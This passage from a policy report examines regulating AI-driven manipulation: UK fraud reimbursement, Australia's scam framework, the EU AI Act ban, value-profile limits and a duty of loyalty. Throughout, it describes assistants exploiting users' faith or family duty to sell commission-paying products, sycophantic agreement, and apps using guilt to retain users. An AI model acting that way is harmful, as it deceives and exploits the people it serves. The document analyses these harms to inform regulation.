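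Some of the fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international payments, which are outside the rule, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase had shifted from domestic transfers, the real reduction would be £34 million a year, less than the £44–56 million that Frontier Economics estimates the policies cost firms in prevention and administration. That assumption is pessimistic, because international fraud might have grown anyway, and the comparison leaves out the distress that victims avoided. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges, also outside the rule, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although many of these were already in the main figures.

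The evaluation is weakest on romance fraud. UK Finance objects that counting scams by the date of payment misses those that victims take a long time to recognise, and its own figures for romance scams are rising. Frontier Economics acknowledges that it can't yet judge the effect on long-running scams. Victims must also claim within 13 months, which may be too soon for someone who still believes in the relationship.

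Critics of reimbursement worry that people will take less care if they expect a refund. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, but only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it couldn't have made most people less careful. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of care, though they said carelessness was hard to prove.

Outcomes still depend heavily on the bank. Firms reimbursed between 21% and 94% of losses, though part of that range reflects differences in how they recorded cases. They also varied in how often they judged customers vulnerable, from 2% to 38% of claims.

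### Who else could pay

The reimbursement rule makes British banks pay but doesn't require online platforms to contribute, even though most of the frauds begin there. In the FCA's review, 85% of the romance fraud cases started on social media, dating sites or other online platforms.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, spreads responsibility more widely. It requires companies in designated industries to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government chose banks, telecoms firms and some digital platforms as the first industries to designate. Companies also get some protection from lawsuits when they block activity in good faith, for up to 28 days, while investigating a suspected scam.

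Australian victims have no automatic right to a refund. A company owes compensation if it failed to meet its obligations, and several companies may split the cost. This is fairer to a bank that did everything it reasonably could, but the victim may have to wait while companies argue over who is responsible. Australia's framework is too new to have produced results comparable with Britain's.

An assistant's operator could be liable under either approach. Courts can already hold a company to what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

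That case was simple because the chatbot made a false statement that the passenger could show to the tribunal. It would be harder to prove that an assistant used someone's sense of family duty to sell them a poor investment. The user would need the conversation, the operator's instructions, the stored profile and any commission details, and the operator holds most of these. A workable rule would require operators to keep these records and give them to an independent adjudicator, who could presume the operator was at fault if any were missing.

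A rule could require an operator to return its commission and cover the user's loss when its assistant recommends something that earns the commission and either hides the commission or makes a false claim. Like the British rule, this would put the cost on a company that can change the system, whether or not anyone intended the manipulation. Requiring full reimbursement for every bad outcome would go too far, since a sound investment can lose money. The narrower rule wouldn't help with a fraudster's agent, because a criminal who has disappeared won't pay.

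### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Some manipulation by AI is already illegal in the European Union. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its ban on manipulative AI has four conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
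- **Distortion:** the aim or the effect is to change people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Decision:** people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- **Harm:** this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A romance fraudster's agent would clearly meet these conditions, though the fraud was already illegal. The ban could also reach a lawful company, because it can apply to a system that has the prohibited effect even if the company didn't aim for it. According to the Act's introduction, the provider need not have intended significant harm either. This makes it easier to apply the ban to manipulation that arises from training, although a company could argue that a technique nobody chose isn't "purposefully" manipulative.

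Commercial steering is the most difficult case. Suppose an assistant persuades someone to put £50,000 in a fund that charges 0.5 percentage points more than an equivalent one. If the investments grow by 5% a year before the extra charge, the customer will have about £12,000 less after 20 years. Under the Act, harm can accumulate over time, but ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't in itself harmful manipulation. A regulator would have to decide whether the assistant had impaired the customer's judgement or just sold them an expensive product.

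Article 5 also bans systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Values such as faith and family duty aren't on this list, so the general ban on manipulation would have to cover an agent that exploits them. Loneliness isn't listed either, but it might count in some circumstances.

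### Keeping value profiles away from sales

A more direct protection would limit what an operator can do with a value profile. European data protection law treats religious and philosophical beliefs and political opinions as sensitive, and companies usually need explicit consent to use them. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data. But that ban covers services that publish users' content, so it may not apply to a recommendation in a private chat. Values such as independence or duty to one's parents aren't treated as sensitive unless they reveal something that is.

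An operator could store the profile separately and prevent its sales software from reading it. It then couldn't use the profile to search for devout customers or write a pitch in advance for people who value security. This would work less well during a conversation, where a model can infer what someone values from the last few messages. The operator would also have to instruct the assistant not to use such inferences to sell, and check that it complied.

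A complete separation would also stop an assistant from using a customer's faith to find a suitable savings account. It would be better to let values affect which products the assistant considers, but stop it from using those values to promote the product that pays the operator most. In the share-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the AI used values only for promotion.

Auditors could test for this by repeating the same request with and without the profile, and with the commission attached to different products. The recommendation should follow the customer's values whatever the commission. If it followed the commission instead, the operator would be using the profile for its own benefit. Auditors should also compare the wording, because an assistant could recommend the same fund to everyone but mention God only to some customers.

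### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers already owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal information. Such a duty would forbid an assistant's operator from using what it knows about users against them, and lawmakers would not need to foresee every tactic.

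The duty's breadth is also its main weakness. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company whose profits depend on exploiting users' data can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A duty would therefore need to rule out some business models, such as those that rely on secret commissions, instead of asking companies to balance users' interests against shareholders'.

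It would also have to settle what a user's interests are. Booth wanted to send money to Donnie. Obeying her would have helped the fraudster, but overruling her would have treated her as unable to run her own life. Without taking control of her account, a loyal assistant could, as a good solicitor might, state the evidence plainly, suggest an independent check, and decline to help disguise the payment from her bank.

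A duty of loyalty would require more than friendliness, since a sycophantic assistant can appear devoted to its user while agreeing with a mistake. Developers could train for loyalty by rewarding advice that users still endorse months later, after they know the result. This would be slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up ratings. It would also be imperfect, because a person who depends on an assistant may endorse whatever it said.

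### Harm without a payment

Thongbue Wongbandue died after setting out to meet a chatbot that had never taken his savings, so a bank would have had no payment to hold and a reimbursement scheme would have had nothing to refund. There is also no payment to delay or refund when a companion app takes up someone's evenings or an assistant convinces a user that a faithful partner is cheating.

Some of these harms still involve an act that an assistant could delay. An assistant that has written a romantic message could offer to hold it until morning, since some Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues regretted sending such messages. It could also suggest waiting when someone plans to resign, cut off a relative or travel to meet a person they know only online. The delay should be optional in most of these cases, because someone leaving a violent partner may need to act at once.

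When users lose time rather than money, there is no single moment at which to intervene. They could set a time limit in advance, as with spending, and a trusted contact might notice that they have stopped going out. The operator could also agree not to use guilt or curiosity to keep users from leaving a conversation.

Manipulation is even harder to prove when the harm is a changed belief, because people also change their minds in good conversations. A regulator could compare the opinions of people who use different versions of an assistant, as researchers do in persuasion experiments. The comparison could show that an operator was pushing its users in one direction, even if no individual user could prove it.

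Compensation may cover a few of the worst cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as savings lost through bad advice, or wasted time and false beliefs that don't lead to illness.
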